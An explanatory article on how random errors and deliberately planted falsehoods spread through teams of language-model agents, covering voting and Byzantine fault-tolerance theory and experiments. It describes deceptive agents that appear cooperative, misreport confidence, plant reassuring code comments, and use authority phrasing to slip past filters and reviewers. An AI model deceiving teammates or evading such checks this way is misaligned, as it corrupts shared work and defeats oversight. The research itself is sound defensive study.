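# Random errors versus targeted deception in teams of language-model agents

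## Agent teams and two kinds of planted error

A large language model is a program that has learned to continue a given text by training on a very large body of text. A language-model agent is such a model with a task, instructions and usually tools, and an agent team is several agents exchanging messages to produce one answer or piece of work. Researchers test how reliable such teams are by planting wrong content in them. Some experiments plant random errors, which are mistakes whose place and content were not chosen to lead the team to a particular wrong result. Others plant targeted falsehoods, which are false content that bears on the task and that an experimenter or an agent chose because it supports a wrong result. It is hard to test whether deception does more harm than accident, as one might expect, because the two kinds of experiment usually differ in several respects besides the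 intent behind the error.

### Agents, teams and structures

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, define an agent by its starting instructions (the prompt), the running record of its conversation, and its ability to act on its surroundings, for example through tools. Anthropic's manual page *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a commercial example of a team, an experimental feature of the company's programming tool. One session leads and assigns work. The teammates keep separate conversation records, pick tasks from a shared list, and write to one another through a mailbox. A message is text added to another agent's input, and the receiving agent often has little other evidence for deciding whether to believe the teammate who sent it.

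Take a team of three agents, a manager, a coder and a tester, working for an online shop. The shop's rule is that orders of 50 euros or more ship free. The manager passes on the rule, the coder writes a function that applies it, and the tester tries the function out. A correct version is two lines of Python:

```python
def ships_free(total):
    return total >= 50
```

These agents could be connected in any of three structures that Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) take from management science in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. In a chain, which they call "linear", messages travel one way, A → B → C, so the manager briefs the coder and the coder hands the function to the tester. In a group of equals, which they call "flat", every agent exchanges messages with every other, so the tester can return the code and the coder can query the rule. In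 a hierarchy, A → (B ↔ C), one agent is above others that talk among themselves, so the manager gives the order and the coder and tester pass drafts back and forth. Huang and colleagues also define a hierarchy formally, as a tree in which every agent except the top one has exactly one superior. Taken literally, this definition excludes the two-way talk between B and C, so the arrows are the better guide.

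Other papers use the same words differently. *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (2025), a survey, sorts teams by whether decisions are made by a central agent, by many agents, or through layers of authority. *COOP²* (2026) creates its structures purely through instructions, telling one agent to issue directives and the others to wait for and acknowledge them. Its "chain" is a speaking order, because the first speaker's message goes to everyone. The "Flat" team in *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a chain of a planner, a worker, a verifier and a decision-maker, with an extra direct line from the worker to the decision-maker. This is very different from a group of equals, so "flat" teams in different papers may have quite different structures.

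A team also needs a way to settle on one answer. In a majority vote, each agent answers and the most common answer wins. In a debate, agents also read each other's answers and revise their own. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had each agent answer alone, then showed it the other agents' answers and told it to write an updated response. They repeated this second step for further rounds, and compared debate with a majority vote among agents that had not conferred. The two procedures can be combined. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), the debate ends in a majority vote, and in *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), agents talk for three rounds before they vote.

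*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) compares voting with a "consensus" rule, which takes the last speaker's answer at the final turn as the team's answer. Suppose the three agents must say whether an order of exactly 50 euros ships free. The manager and the tester correctly say it does, but the coder says it doesn't. A vote gives the right answer regardless of who speaks last. The consensus rule gives the wrong answer if the coder speaks last and hasn't changed its answer.

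### One function, two errors

Now suppose an experimenter plants a random error in the coder's work, and the second line breaks off:

```python
def ships_free(total):
    return total >=
```

This is a syntactic error, a mistake of form. The function will not run at all, and a tester that tries it on any order gets an error message. A targeted falsehood might look like this:

```python
def ships_free(total):
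    return total > 50  # boundary checked against the shop's rule
```

The function runs. It gives the right result for an order of 20 euros and for one of 80, and it goes wrong only at exactly 50, where the customer now pays for delivery. A mistake of this sort, in well-formed content with the wrong meaning, is a semantic error. The words after the # sign are a comment, which has no effect on what the function does. It is there for the other agents, and it discourages the one test that would expose the fault. Huang and colleagues print a case of the same kind, in which faulty code carries a comment that someone has corrected the bug. (Their written definition of a syntactic error, as a breach of logical or factual correctness, fits a semantic error better, but their examples follow the usual sense.)

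Random errors can also be hard to notice, although the one in these two snippets is obvious. A program that corrupts lines at random could just as well produce `total >= 5`, which runs without error but makes shipping free on nearly every order. An honest coder could also write `total > 50` by mistake, and the tester would then receive the same line that a deceptive coder would have sent, without the comment.

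### Five properties that change together

At least five things can differ between one planted error and another, and experiments often change several of them at a stroke.

The two kinds of error are named for intent, meaning whether someone chose the content to mislead. *AVCORP* (2026), a paper on resisting deception, places intent in the deceiver's model of what the target believes. For example, a deceptive coder writes `> 50` because it expects the tester to try round numbers well away from the limit. Intent is hard to establish from the output alone, since an agent that gives a wrong answer may simply be bad at the task. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each case in a neutral version and in a version that adds an inducement to deceive, such as pressure or an incentive, and compares the two.

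Planted errors also differ in whether their content looks valid. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) plant both kinds in *MAS-FIRE*. For some faults, they break the format of an agent's request to a tool, for example by leaving out a bracket. For others, they have a second language model rewrite the message so that it still reads smoothly but is wrong, for example by deleting the word "likely" from a guess.

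A falsehood must also be relevant to the task to affect the result. A false statement about the shop's opening hours does not affect the delivery function, however convincing it is. Becker and colleagues vary truth and relevance separately. Their honest agents receive a passage that is either true or false and either relevant or irrelevant, and a further condition uses filler of similar length with no content. Comparing the two relevant passages shows the effect of falsity, comparing the two false ones shows the effect of relevance, and the filler condition measures the effect of the extra reading alone.

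An agent may also repeat an error, or several agents may make the same one. If two of three agents get the limit wrong, one writing 5 and the other 500, no wrong limit has a majority, but if both write `> 50`, they outvote the agent that is right. A single agent repeating its mistake is a milder form of this problem, because the mistake comes back after someone has corrected it.

Finally, a coder that plants an error may argue for it. The comment in the code already does this in a small way, and the coder can go further by answering the tester's objection with "the rule says more than 50, I looked it up." A program that alters a message on its way to the tester cannot argue for the error, and the honest coder whose message it altered may well disown the line when the tester asks about it.

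The versions of the function compare as follows, if each appears once and in one agent's work only:

| Planted line | Chosen to mislead | Looks valid | Bears on the task | Recurs or agrees | Argued for |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| `return total >=`, random | no | no | yes | no | no |
| `return total >= 5`, random | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| `return total > 50`, honest slip | no | yes | yes | no | no |
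| `return total > 50` with the comment, deceptive coder | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

Suppose that a team solves 78 of 100 tasks when experimenters plant errors like the one in the top row, and 60 when they plant errors like the one in the bottom row. The two rows differ in intent, apparent validity and advocacy, so the 18-task difference does not isolate the effect of deception or show how much each property contributes. The effects may not add up either, since a reassuring comment is of little use on code that will not run. An experimenter has to plant the same wrong boundary with and without the comment to measure the comment's effect, and compare the top two rows, where neither error is intentional and only the form changes, to measure the effect of validity. Five yes-or-no properties make 32 combinations, and a study that tests two of them can attribute the difference to one property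 only if the other four stay fixed.

Intent differs from the other four because changing it, while keeping the text of every message the same, changes nothing that the teammates can see. If deception does more harm than accident, the extra harm must come from the deceiver's choices: which line to falsify, how to word it, when to speak, and how to reply when challenged. The useful questions are therefore which of these choices cause the harm and whether accidental errors ever match them.

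### How planted errors enter

Experimenters can edit messages in transit with a program, such as Huang and colleagues' AutoInject, that rewrites what the coder sends to the tester. This gives them exact control over two quantities: the share of an agent's messages that contain planted errors (the message error rate, P_m) and the share of lines or sentences made wrong in each affected message (the within-message error rate, P_e). The coder is not instructed to make errors or told that its messages are edited.

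Experimenters can also plant errors by changing an agent's instructions. Huang and colleagues' other tool, AutoTransform, rewrites an agent's role description so that the agent itself makes stealthy mistakes, though nobody can guarantee how many. An agent instructed to mislead the others while appearing cooperative is deceptive in the full sense. Experimenters can change the victim's instructions too. Jia and colleagues tell a checking agent to trust a teammate's output without verifying it, and then corrupt that output. Such an experiment tests an error and a disabled check together.

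Becker and colleagues plant an error without making any agent dishonest. They add a false passage to the task that some agents receive, present it as extra information, and give no hint that it may be wrong. These misinformed agents follow their instructions honestly but start from a false premise. They can still argue for the error at length, so this method separates advocacy from the intent to deceive.

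The last route is faulty delivery, where nobody writes anything false. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that delays, drops or shortens messages between agents. Zhou and colleagues also replay stale messages and deliver partial ones that remain readable. If the manager writes "orders of 50 euros or more ship free, except furniture" and the last two words go missing, the coder receives a well-formed but wrong rule. The extremes have older names in fault-tolerant computing. A component that stops responding has a crash fault, and one that may behave in any way, including sending different false messages to different partners, has a Byzantine fault.

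### What the experiments measure

The most common measure is the accuracy drop, which is the team's score in a clean run, without planted errors, minus its score with them. If the team solves 80 of 100 tasks in the clean run and 60 with planted errors, the drop is 20 percentage points. Some studies count only the tasks solved in the clean run, which can give a different result. Suppose that 56 of the 60 successes are among the original 80 and the other 4 are tasks the team failed in the clean run, which can happen because language models' outputs vary from run to run. The team has then lost 24 of its 80 original successes, or 30%. Zhou and colleagues call this the clean-conditional loss. Jia and colleagues report the share of originally solved tasks that the team still solves, here 70%, as a robustness score.

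When a study adds a defence, such as a reviewer that checks messages before the team uses them, it may report the share of lost performance recovered:

share recovered = (score with errors and defence − score with errors) / (clean score − score with errors)

If the reviewer raises the faulty team's score from 60 to 75, it has recovered 15 of the 20 lost points, or 75%. Part of that recovery may be unrelated to the planted errors, because a reviewer may also fix mistakes the team would have made anyway. Running the defences on error-free teams as well, as Huang and colleagues do, can check for this. The percentage recovered also becomes unstable when the original loss is small, because the divisor is then close to zero.

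Becker and colleagues measure how answers spread between agents using an adoption rate, the probability that an uninformed agent that disagreed with a source at one turn holds that source's answer at the next. They calculate it once with the misinformed agent as the source and once with an ordinary dissenting teammate. Because the rate is per disagreement, it separates an agent's persuasiveness from how often it dissents. They separately record how often the misinformed agent states the intended wrong answer, since an agent may read a false passage and still answer correctly.

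A team can reach the right answer without ever detecting the fault, so noticing and repair need to be measured separately from task success. Jia and colleagues use three measures. Suppose 100 runs contain a planted fault. If the team reacts to the fault in 40 of them, the occurrence rate is 40%. If it corrects the fault in 30 of those 40, the local success rate is 75%, and if it completes the task in 24 of the 40, the final success rate is 60%. The last two rates differ when the team fixes the fault but still fails the task, perhaps because it lost other information along the way.

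A silent failure is a run that fails without anything having signalled the fault when it occurred. The broken line in the delivery function produces a signal as soon as someone runs it, but the misplaced boundary produces none if the tester tries only 20 and 80. Zhou and colleagues report the silent-failure rate as a share of failed runs, and also give silent failures as a share of all runs with planted faults. Both figures leave out runs whose records are too incomplete to show whether anything signalled a fault. The second figure is lower whenever some teams recover, so silent-failure rates from different studies are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

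## Predictions from voting theory and fault-tolerant computing

Two older theories predict how much harm a faulty member can do to a team. Voting theory gives the chance that a majority is right, and fault-tolerant computing gives the number of members a group needs when some fail or lie. Both assume that honest members follow a fixed rule whatever the others argue. Language-model agents don't, which explains most of the disagreement between the experiments below.

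### What a majority vote can absorb

Suppose that five agents answer a question with four options. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one agent's mistake makes another's no more likely. The team is right if at least three agents vote for the correct option, so the chances of three, four and five correct votes add up:

P(team right) = 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.942

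The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four agents are right. The team is right 94.2% of the time, well above the rate for any single member.

If three or more of the other four agents are right, the team is right however the fifth agent votes. This happens in 81.9% of cases. The fifth vote decides the outcome only when exactly two of the four are right, which happens in 15.4% of cases. A fifth agent that guesses among the four options is right in a quarter of these, so the team is right 85.8% of the time. With a fifth agent that is always wrong, the team is right 81.9% of the time. Replacing an honest member with a guesser therefore lowers the team's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, and replacing the guesser with a constant liar lowers it by only 3.8 more.

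The picture changes if the fifth agent is always wrong and also argues so well that the other four are right only 60% of the time. The team then needs three or four correct votes from four weakened agents:

P(team right) = 4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 + 0.6⁴ = 0.3456 + 0.1296 = 0.475

The total loss is 46.7 points, of which 12.3 come from the lost vote and 34.4, or about three quarters, from the influence on the other agents. The fall to 60% is an assumption, but much weaker persuasion also matters. If the other four agents drop only from 80% to 75%, the team is right 73.8% of the time. This small drop reduces the team's accuracy by twice as much as replacing a guesser with a liar.

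So far we have assumed that the team needs three correct votes. Under a plurality vote, the most common answer wins even without a majority, so two correct votes can win if the three wrong votes go to three different options. The right-hand column below assumes that an honest agent's error is equally likely to be any of the three wrong options and that ties are broken at random.

| Fifth agent | Three correct votes needed | Most common answer wins, errors scattered |
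| :- | :- | :- |
| Honest, right 80% of the time | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Guesses among four options | 85.8% | 92.5% |
| Always wrong | 81.9% | 90.5% |
| Always wrong, and lowers the others to 60% | 47.5% | 66.7% |

Scattering the wrong votes helps most where the team is weakest. But the bottom right figure is too high, because a persuader pushes the others towards its own answer. If every wrong vote goes to the same option, the plurality vote does no better than the majority vote, and the figure returns to 47.5%. A targeted falsehood can therefore do damage in two ways that a random error usually can't, by taking votes from the right answer and by concentrating the wrong votes on one option.

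Honest errors can gather in one place too. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, a proposal from the agent vendor Lyzr, split a job into small steps, run each step several times on different models, and let the outputs vote. Their calculation is the one above, written for errors. With n agents that each err with probability p, the chance of a wrong majority is at most

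P_ind = Σ (from k = ⌈n/2⌉ to n) of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from n. Five agents that each err 5% of the time produce a wrong majority in 0.116% of cases. Thirteen such agents bring the figure to about one in a million, and the company reports 3.4 defects per million steps, the target that gives the Six Sigma method of quality control its name.

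The calculation relies on independence, and Patel and colleagues also give a formula for errors that are correlated to a degree ρ:

P_corr ≤ (1 − ρ) × P_ind + ρ × p

Patel and colleagues put ρ at 0.42 for repeated runs of one model and at about 0.08 for models from different families. With ρ = 0.08 and p = 0.05, the formula's second term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 defects per million, however many agents vote. For the formula to guarantee 3.4 per million with thirteen agents, ρ would have to be below about 0.00005. The paper puts the tolerable correlation near 0.99, which doesn't follow from the formula. Another weakness is that the voting procedure accepts an answer once 60% of the outputs agree, so three matching wrong answers among the first five are accepted before any further agents run. They acknowledge that voting cannot correct a bias that all the agents share, and such a bias can defeat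 the vote even if nobody intended it.

### How many members a team needs

Results in fault-tolerant computing are guarantees rather than probabilities. They give the size a group needs to function whichever f of its members fail. That size depends on what a failed member can do.

If f members of a group of 2f + 1 crash and stop responding, the remaining f + 1 are still a majority of the original group. Any two majorities share at least one member, so two parts of the group that have lost contact cannot both have a majority and make different decisions. With only 2f members, f crashes would leave exactly half, and if half the members were enough to decide, two halves that lost contact could make different decisions. A group of 2f + 1 is also large enough for a simple vote in which f members give wrong answers and everybody sees the same ballots, because the f + 1 correct votes outnumber the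 f wrong ones.

Byzantine faults call for a larger group, because honest members may receive conflicting messages. Suppose the manager of the web-shop team tells the coder that an order of exactly 50 euros ships free, and tells the tester that it doesn't. When the two compare notes, the coder learns that the tester reports a different rule. Either the manager lied to one of them or the tester is misreporting, and the coder cannot tell which. A second tester resolves this. The coder and the two testers now tell one another what the manager said, and each goes by the majority of the three reports. If the manager lied, the three honest receivers all hold the same three reports and reach the same conclusion. If one tester lies, the other two receivers each have two true reports against one false one. One liar therefore requires four members, and f liars require 3f + 1. (Signatures that nobody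 can forge would remove the difficulty, since the coder could ask to see the message that the manager signed.)

The number of Byzantine members a team can tolerate also depends on how its members are connected. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) gives the classical result that honest members can always reach agreement if and only if the Byzantine members number less than a third of the group and less than half of the network's connectivity. Connectivity is the smallest number of members whose removal splits the network. A line of agents has a connectivity of one, so it cannot tolerate even one Byzantine member.

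Patel and colleagues accept the smaller number, 2f + 1, because they regard models' errors as non-adversarial. They loosely call these errors crash faults, although a crashed component gives no answer rather than a wrong one. The smaller number is still enough for a vote on shared ballots, even with liars, provided that they can only cast a wrong vote. This is because the additional f members are needed to deal with conflicting messages, not malice as such. Many agent teams put every message into a shared record, which rules out conflicting messages.

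Neither bound accounts for persuasion. The proofs assume that honest members process a faulty member's message as a value, according to a rule, so a false value has the same effect however persuasively it is worded. The proofs also guarantee only that honest members will agree, and if they all start with the same mistake, they will agree on it.

### Filters that discard outliers

Where members hold numbers, such as sensor readings, each can protect itself without knowing who is faulty. The best-known method is W-MSR, short for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) describes how it works for a chosen number F of tolerated faults. In every round, each member:

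1. collects its neighbours' values and compares them with its own;
2. discards the F largest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are F or fewer;
3. discards the F smallest of the values below its own, in the same way;
4. moves to a weighted average of its own value and the ones that remain.

For example, suppose F = 1 and an agent estimates that a job will take 20 hours. Its honest neighbours estimate 18, 21 and 22 hours, and a faulty neighbour sends 50. The agent discards 18 and 50 and averages the rest. If the faulty neighbour sends 21.5 instead, the agent discards the honest estimates of 18 and 22 and keeps the false one.

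The value 21.5 meets the filter's own standard, because *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* defines safety for W-MSR as agreement on a value within the range where the honest members started. For thermometers in one room, any value in that range may be good enough. But if the group is estimating a job that will really take 18 hours, a liar that stays inside the range can keep pulling the group away from the truth without looking extreme. Random errors are often extreme, which makes them easy to filter out, whereas a plausible lie is designed to be close to what honest members might say.

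The filter also needs a well-connected network, since each member discards information. The usual condition is r-robustness, which means that for any two separate groups of members, at least one group contains a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. This prevents two groups from each filtering the other out. If no member has more than F faulty neighbours, (2F + 1)-robustness is enough for W-MSR to succeed.

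Text poses a further problem for these filters, because a paragraph of argument has no largest or smallest value. *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus in Adversarial Environment* (2020) notes that the filters assume a single number per member and that existing extensions to several dimensions lack an efficient method.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested a close variant of W-MSR on a task that does use single numbers. Fifteen honest agents, running a small Llama model, had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50 while a growing number, B, of Byzantine agents tried to prevent agreement. The filter removed the B largest and B smallest proposals before each honest agent saw them. Without the filter, agreement became rarer as B grew, and the agents often failed to agree even where a suitable procedure exists under the 3f + 1 bound. Adding the filter led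 to agreement in nearly every run, including runs with more Byzantine agents than the bound allows.

This success is only limited evidence that the filter works against deception. First, the Byzantine agents had instructions to push towards the top or bottom of the scale, and the filter removes those extreme values. Anand and Pappas point out that values inside the honest range could evade it. Second, with no Byzantine agents, trimming six values from each end raised agreement from 60% to 100% of ten runs, so some of the gain under attack came from making ordinary coordination easier. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Persuasion from Within* that attacks by a deceiver trained to persuade remain effective against existing Byzantine-resilience defences.

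### Six faulty agents, or one

The tests with language models seem to contradict each other. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team of seven agents kept reaching correct answers on school mathematics even with six "malicious" members, when the classical limit is two. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) reports that a single disruptive agent was enough to make agreement collapse.

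Zheng and colleagues connected seven agents in networks of several shapes and gave them ten mathematics problems. The team settled on the right answer for 70% to 90% of the problems, depending on the network. But none of the six malicious agents were told to deceive. They ran GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model than the seventh agent's GPT-4o-mini, and received the same request to solve the problem step by step. The seven agents' average accuracy was between 63% and 71% before they exchanged anything. The one strong agent can contribute at most 14 points to that average, so the six weak ones must have averaged at least 57%. An ordinary vote can easily handle a team in which most of the "faulty" members are usually right.

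The same teams did much worse on ten harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game, where the correct response is to answer. Initial accuracy was only 23% to 34%, so here the weak agents were wrong most of the time. In a star, where every message passes through a central agent, the team got 90% of the questions right with the strong agent at the centre and 10% with a weak agent there. Teams got 80% when every agent was connected to every other and 20% when the agents formed a chain. Accuracy varied this widely even though the weak agents' errors were all honest.

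Zheng and colleagues then built a protocol, CP-WBFT, that weights answers by confidence. Each agent adopts the answer of a neighbour that is more confident than itself, and the team then picks the answer with the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties. A single confident agent can therefore outweigh six hesitant ones. The protocol measures confidence either by asking the agent for a number between 0 and 1 or by using a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether the answer is right. Asking the agent gave 90% to 100% correct team answers in mathematics but only 20% to 40% on the safety questions.

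The probe gave the more striking result. Zheng and colleagues used two versions of Llama and picked questions that the older version always got wrong, so the six weak agents were wrong on everything. The team still settled on the right answer for all ten questions in both subjects, in every network. It thus tolerated six wrong members, but the test covered very few questions and the method requires reading the agents' internals. The result also shows that when an honest weak agent is wrong, its internal state contains evidence of the error.

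An agent that misreports its confidence removes that sign. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* with teams of four strong honest agents, two weak honest ones and one adversary, which replayed stored answers from the weak model and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. On 100 harder mathematics problems, the team's majority answer was right on only 35% to 43% under CP-WBFT with self-reported confidence. The strong agents' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 41% and 50%, because the protocol required them to defer to the most confident neighbour. Greater ability did not protect agents in a test on competition mathematics, where four GPT-5.6 agents that each solved every problem alone fell to 10% under the protocol when they faced three adversaries.

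In Lee and colleagues' own method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), agents ignore what senders claim about themselves. Each agent uses its own model to score its answer and its neighbours' answers, discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers that rank below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. This adapts W-MSR to text by ranking answers by judged quality instead of numerical size. With SAC, the team's majority was right on 79% to 80% of the same 100 problems, and the four strong agents ended at 93% in the competition test. The protection depends on the receiver's judgement. SAC guarantees only that a retained answer scores at least as well as the lowest-scoring reliable one, so a falsehood that the receiver finds convincing is kept. Lee and colleagues also warn that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers.

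One of their comparisons bears directly on whether deception does more harm than honest error. They kept four strong agents and varied the other three from one adversary and two weak honest agents to three adversaries. If adversaries were more harmful than weak agents, accuracy should have fallen. Under SAC, the team got 80% to 90% of problems right with one adversary and 83% to 93% with three. Under CP-WBFT, it did somewhat better with three adversaries than with one. With only 30 problems, each is worth 3.3 points, so the comparison could miss small effects. The adversaries were also very limited, since their answers were no more convincing than a weak agent's and they never argued. Their only deceptive choice was to report false confidence scores, which did great harm under a protocol that relied on the scores but little under one that didn't.

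Berdoz and colleagues instead asked their agents to agree on a number, with no number better than any other. Each honest agent began with a random whole number between 0 and 50. In every round, the agents proposed a number, explained it, and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if at least two thirds of all agents voted to stop within 50 rounds and every honest agent then held the same number, which had to be one of the honest agents' starting numbers.

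Even when all the agents were honest, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Merely mentioning that malicious agents might exist lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Berdoz and colleagues then grouped eight honest agents with one to four Byzantine agents, which were instructed to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. Valid agreement collapsed with just one Byzantine agent. The teams ran out of time and hardly ever settled on a bad value.

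The eight honest agents always had enough votes to stop on their own, even against four disruptors. The honest agents' instructions may explain part of the failure. The version that warned of malicious agents said that *all* agents had to propose the same value to win, although the actual rule counted only the honest ones. An agent that took this literally would have kept waiting for the disruptors to propose the same value.

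The two findings are compatible because the tasks and the faulty agents differed. In Zheng and colleagues' mathematics test, the faulty agents were trying to solve the problem and often did, and any agent could check a neighbour's answer by redoing the calculation. In the number game, the faulty agents were trying to block agreement, and an honest agent had no grounds for rejecting one number over another. The studies also measured success differently. A wrong minority does not change the result of a vote on a calculation, but a single unconvinced honest agent prevents unanimity. The studies therefore provide little evidence on whether six honest failures are worse than one deceiver, though they do suggest that a team copes better with either when its members can check an answer themselves.

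### A model of how errors spread

Voting theory treats influence as a given, such as the fall from 80% to 60% above. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how it builds up over rounds of conversation, borrowing from the mathematics of epidemics. They follow one false claim. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t, in the sense that its output states the claim or depends on it. Then

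s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × f_i(t)

f_i(t) = 1 − Π_j (1 − β × a_ij × s_j(t))

Here a_ij is 1 if agent i reads agent j's messages and 0 otherwise, β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim after reading it from one neighbour, and δ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round. The first equation adds the agents that keep the claim to those that newly adopt it. The second gives the chance that at least one neighbour passes it on. With β = 0.37, an agent that reads the claim from one neighbour adopts it 37% of the time, from two neighbours 60%, and from four 84%. In this model, reading the claim from more neighbours makes adoption more likely even if they add no evidence.

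While few agents hold the claim, the equations simplify, and the claim grows if

β × ρ(A) > δ

where A is the table of all the a_ij and ρ(A) is its spectral radius, the largest of its eigenvalues in absolute size. This number measures how strongly the wiring feeds exposure back into the team. It is 4 for five agents that all read one another and 2 for a hub that exchanges messages with four workers. For a one-way chain it is 0, because nothing ever returns to an earlier agent. The criterion therefore predicts that a claim will fade in a chain, yet the claim reached 92% of the agents in Xie and colleagues' own chain. A claim doesn't need feedback to reach everyone if each agent simply hands it to the next. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic, and for chains it is the wrong one.

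Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to runs with five agents over five rounds. The estimates of β were 0.92 for the chain, 0.67 for the hub and 0.37 for the fully connected team, and δ was 0.025 or less in all three. The planted item was a random, meaningless codeword, and an agent counted as infected if its output contained it. This traces copying cleanly, but agents cannot refute a codeword, so a recovery rate δ near zero is weak evidence of how often they correct a false statement. Xie and colleagues later fitted the model to records of real attacks, where it followed the curves less closely.

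In the model, the first error either arises spontaneously, such as from a language model's fabrication or an outdated fact, or comes from a strategic adversary that chooses the claim and where to insert it. The same equations describe both cases. An adversary raises β and lowers δ by making the claim more credible, and picks a well-connected starting point.

Xie and colleagues measured spontaneous errors and adversarial ones separately, but the results can't be compared because the content, the route and the measure all changed along with the supposed intent. For the spontaneous case, instead of waiting for errors to occur, they placed a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's standing instructions, which makes that agent a misinformed agent in the sense used here. They then measured the share of agents that adopted the notice. In five of six common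 software frameworks for agent teams, every agent did, even where the team included a reviewer, and in the sixth the average was 89%. For the adversary, they inserted other claims through ordinary messages and measured the share of tasks whose final product contained the error.

The adversarial tests allow a more useful comparison, because Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim either plainly or with a phrase of authority such as "per company policy". The plain claim reached the final product in at most 12% of tasks in every setting except the MetaGPT framework on mathematics problems, where the rate was 47%. With the appeal to policy, the rate rose to 85–100% in five frameworks and 32–52% in the sixth, CrewAI. Presenting the claim as an urgent security fix worked about as well. Apparent authority accounts for most of the success here, and false information can acquire it by accident.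 An outdated notice in an agent's instructions carries the same authority without anyone intending to mislead, and it spread just as thoroughly.

Where an error starts matters nearly as much. In LangGraph, a framework with a supervisor and several workers, a claim planted with the supervisor infected the whole team, while one planted with a worker had an infection rate of 9.7%. In CrewAI, the corresponding rates were 100% and 15.9%. If an error struck one of LangGraph's four agents at random, and all three workers behaved like the one tested, the expected rate would be about 32%. An adversary that can choose the supervisor gets 100%, although an honest supervisor's mistake would presumably spread just as far.

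Xie and colleagues also tested defences against the wrapped claims. When each agent was asked to review its own message before sending it, the final product stayed clean in at most 19% of runs. Their own defence splits each message into single claims, compares them with claims already confirmed, and sends back any that conflict. It kept between 58% and 100% of runs clean, depending on its settings, but worked only when it could also block messages. With detection on and blocking off, 3% of runs stayed clean, about the same as with no defence.

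## Experiments that inject errors at a set rate

The theories above assume an error rate and calculate what a team can absorb. Experimenters can also set the rate and measure its effect, as Huang and colleagues did with six existing agent teams in work presented in July 2025. They also ran the same teams with one member instructed to make errors covertly, which made the study an early comparison of the two methods. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, OpenAI models that much stronger ones have long since replaced, so the patterns they found are more useful today than the exact losses they measured.

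### Six teams and two ways to plant errors

Two teams represented each of the three structures. The chains were MetaGPT, which imitates a software company with five agents, and Self-collaboration, which has analysts, coders and testers. The groups of equals were Camel, where a "user" agent keeps instructing an "assistant", and SPP, where one model plays three characters. The hierarchies were MAD, where two debaters argue before a judge, and AgentVerse, which recruits specialists for each job.

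All six teams wrote short Python functions for the 164 problems of HumanEval, a standard programming test. MetaGPT, Camel, MAD and AgentVerse also answered 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, translated 100 ambiguous Chinese sentences into English, and judged which of two chatbot replies was better in 80 cases. In the main trials, one agent at a time was faulty, and its teammates did not know.

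When Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) first released the work, as *On the Resilience of Multi-Agent Systems with Malicious Agents*, they called these agents malicious. The 2025 version calls them faulty, which suits the injection trials better, because there the agent itself is honest and a program edits its messages. That program, AutoInject, works as follows:

1. The experimenter chooses the task, the agent, the type of error and the two rates, P_m and P_e.
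2. Whenever the agent sends a message, the program selects it with probability P_m. It never selects the message that carries the final result, so the team has a chance to recover.
3. In a selected message, the program marks a share P_e of the lines or sentences.
4. A language model receives each marked line, with a description of the task and the type of error, and rewrites the line so that it is wrong.
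5. The program swaps in the wrong lines and sends the message on.

The positions of the errors are therefore random, but a model writes the errors themselves. For code, the model is told to make each line produce wrong results. Huang and colleagues sorted 80 of the resulting errors and found 23 wrong indexes or ranges, 20 wrong calculations and 12 faulty logical conditions, with smaller numbers of endless loops and other faults. Programmers also make these kinds of mistakes by accident. For the judging task, the model is told to reverse a sentence's meaning, so that praise of one chatbot becomes criticism. Because there are only three possible verdicts (win, tie or lose), this comes close to a targeted falsehood.

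AutoTransform produces a deceptive agent instead. A language model reads the agent's role description, identifies its job, lists ways of doing it wrong that teammates would find hard to notice, and rewrites the description to include them without changing the agent's apparent job. When Huang and colleagues asked such agents to put syntax errors in 20% of their lines, they averaged 1.6%. When asked for 40%, they averaged 9.5%, with individual results ranging from 0 to 90%. Therefore, only AutoInject can be used to measure how accuracy changes with the error rate.

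### How accuracy falls as errors become more common

These are the results for GPT-3.5 on the programming problems, averaged over the six teams. The third column is the product of the two rates, which is the expected share of wrong lines in the messages that AutoInject may edit.

| P_m | P_e | Lines made wrong | Problems solved | Loss in points |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0 | – | 0% | 64.7% | – |
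| 0.2 | 0.2 | 4% | 60.6% | 4.2 |
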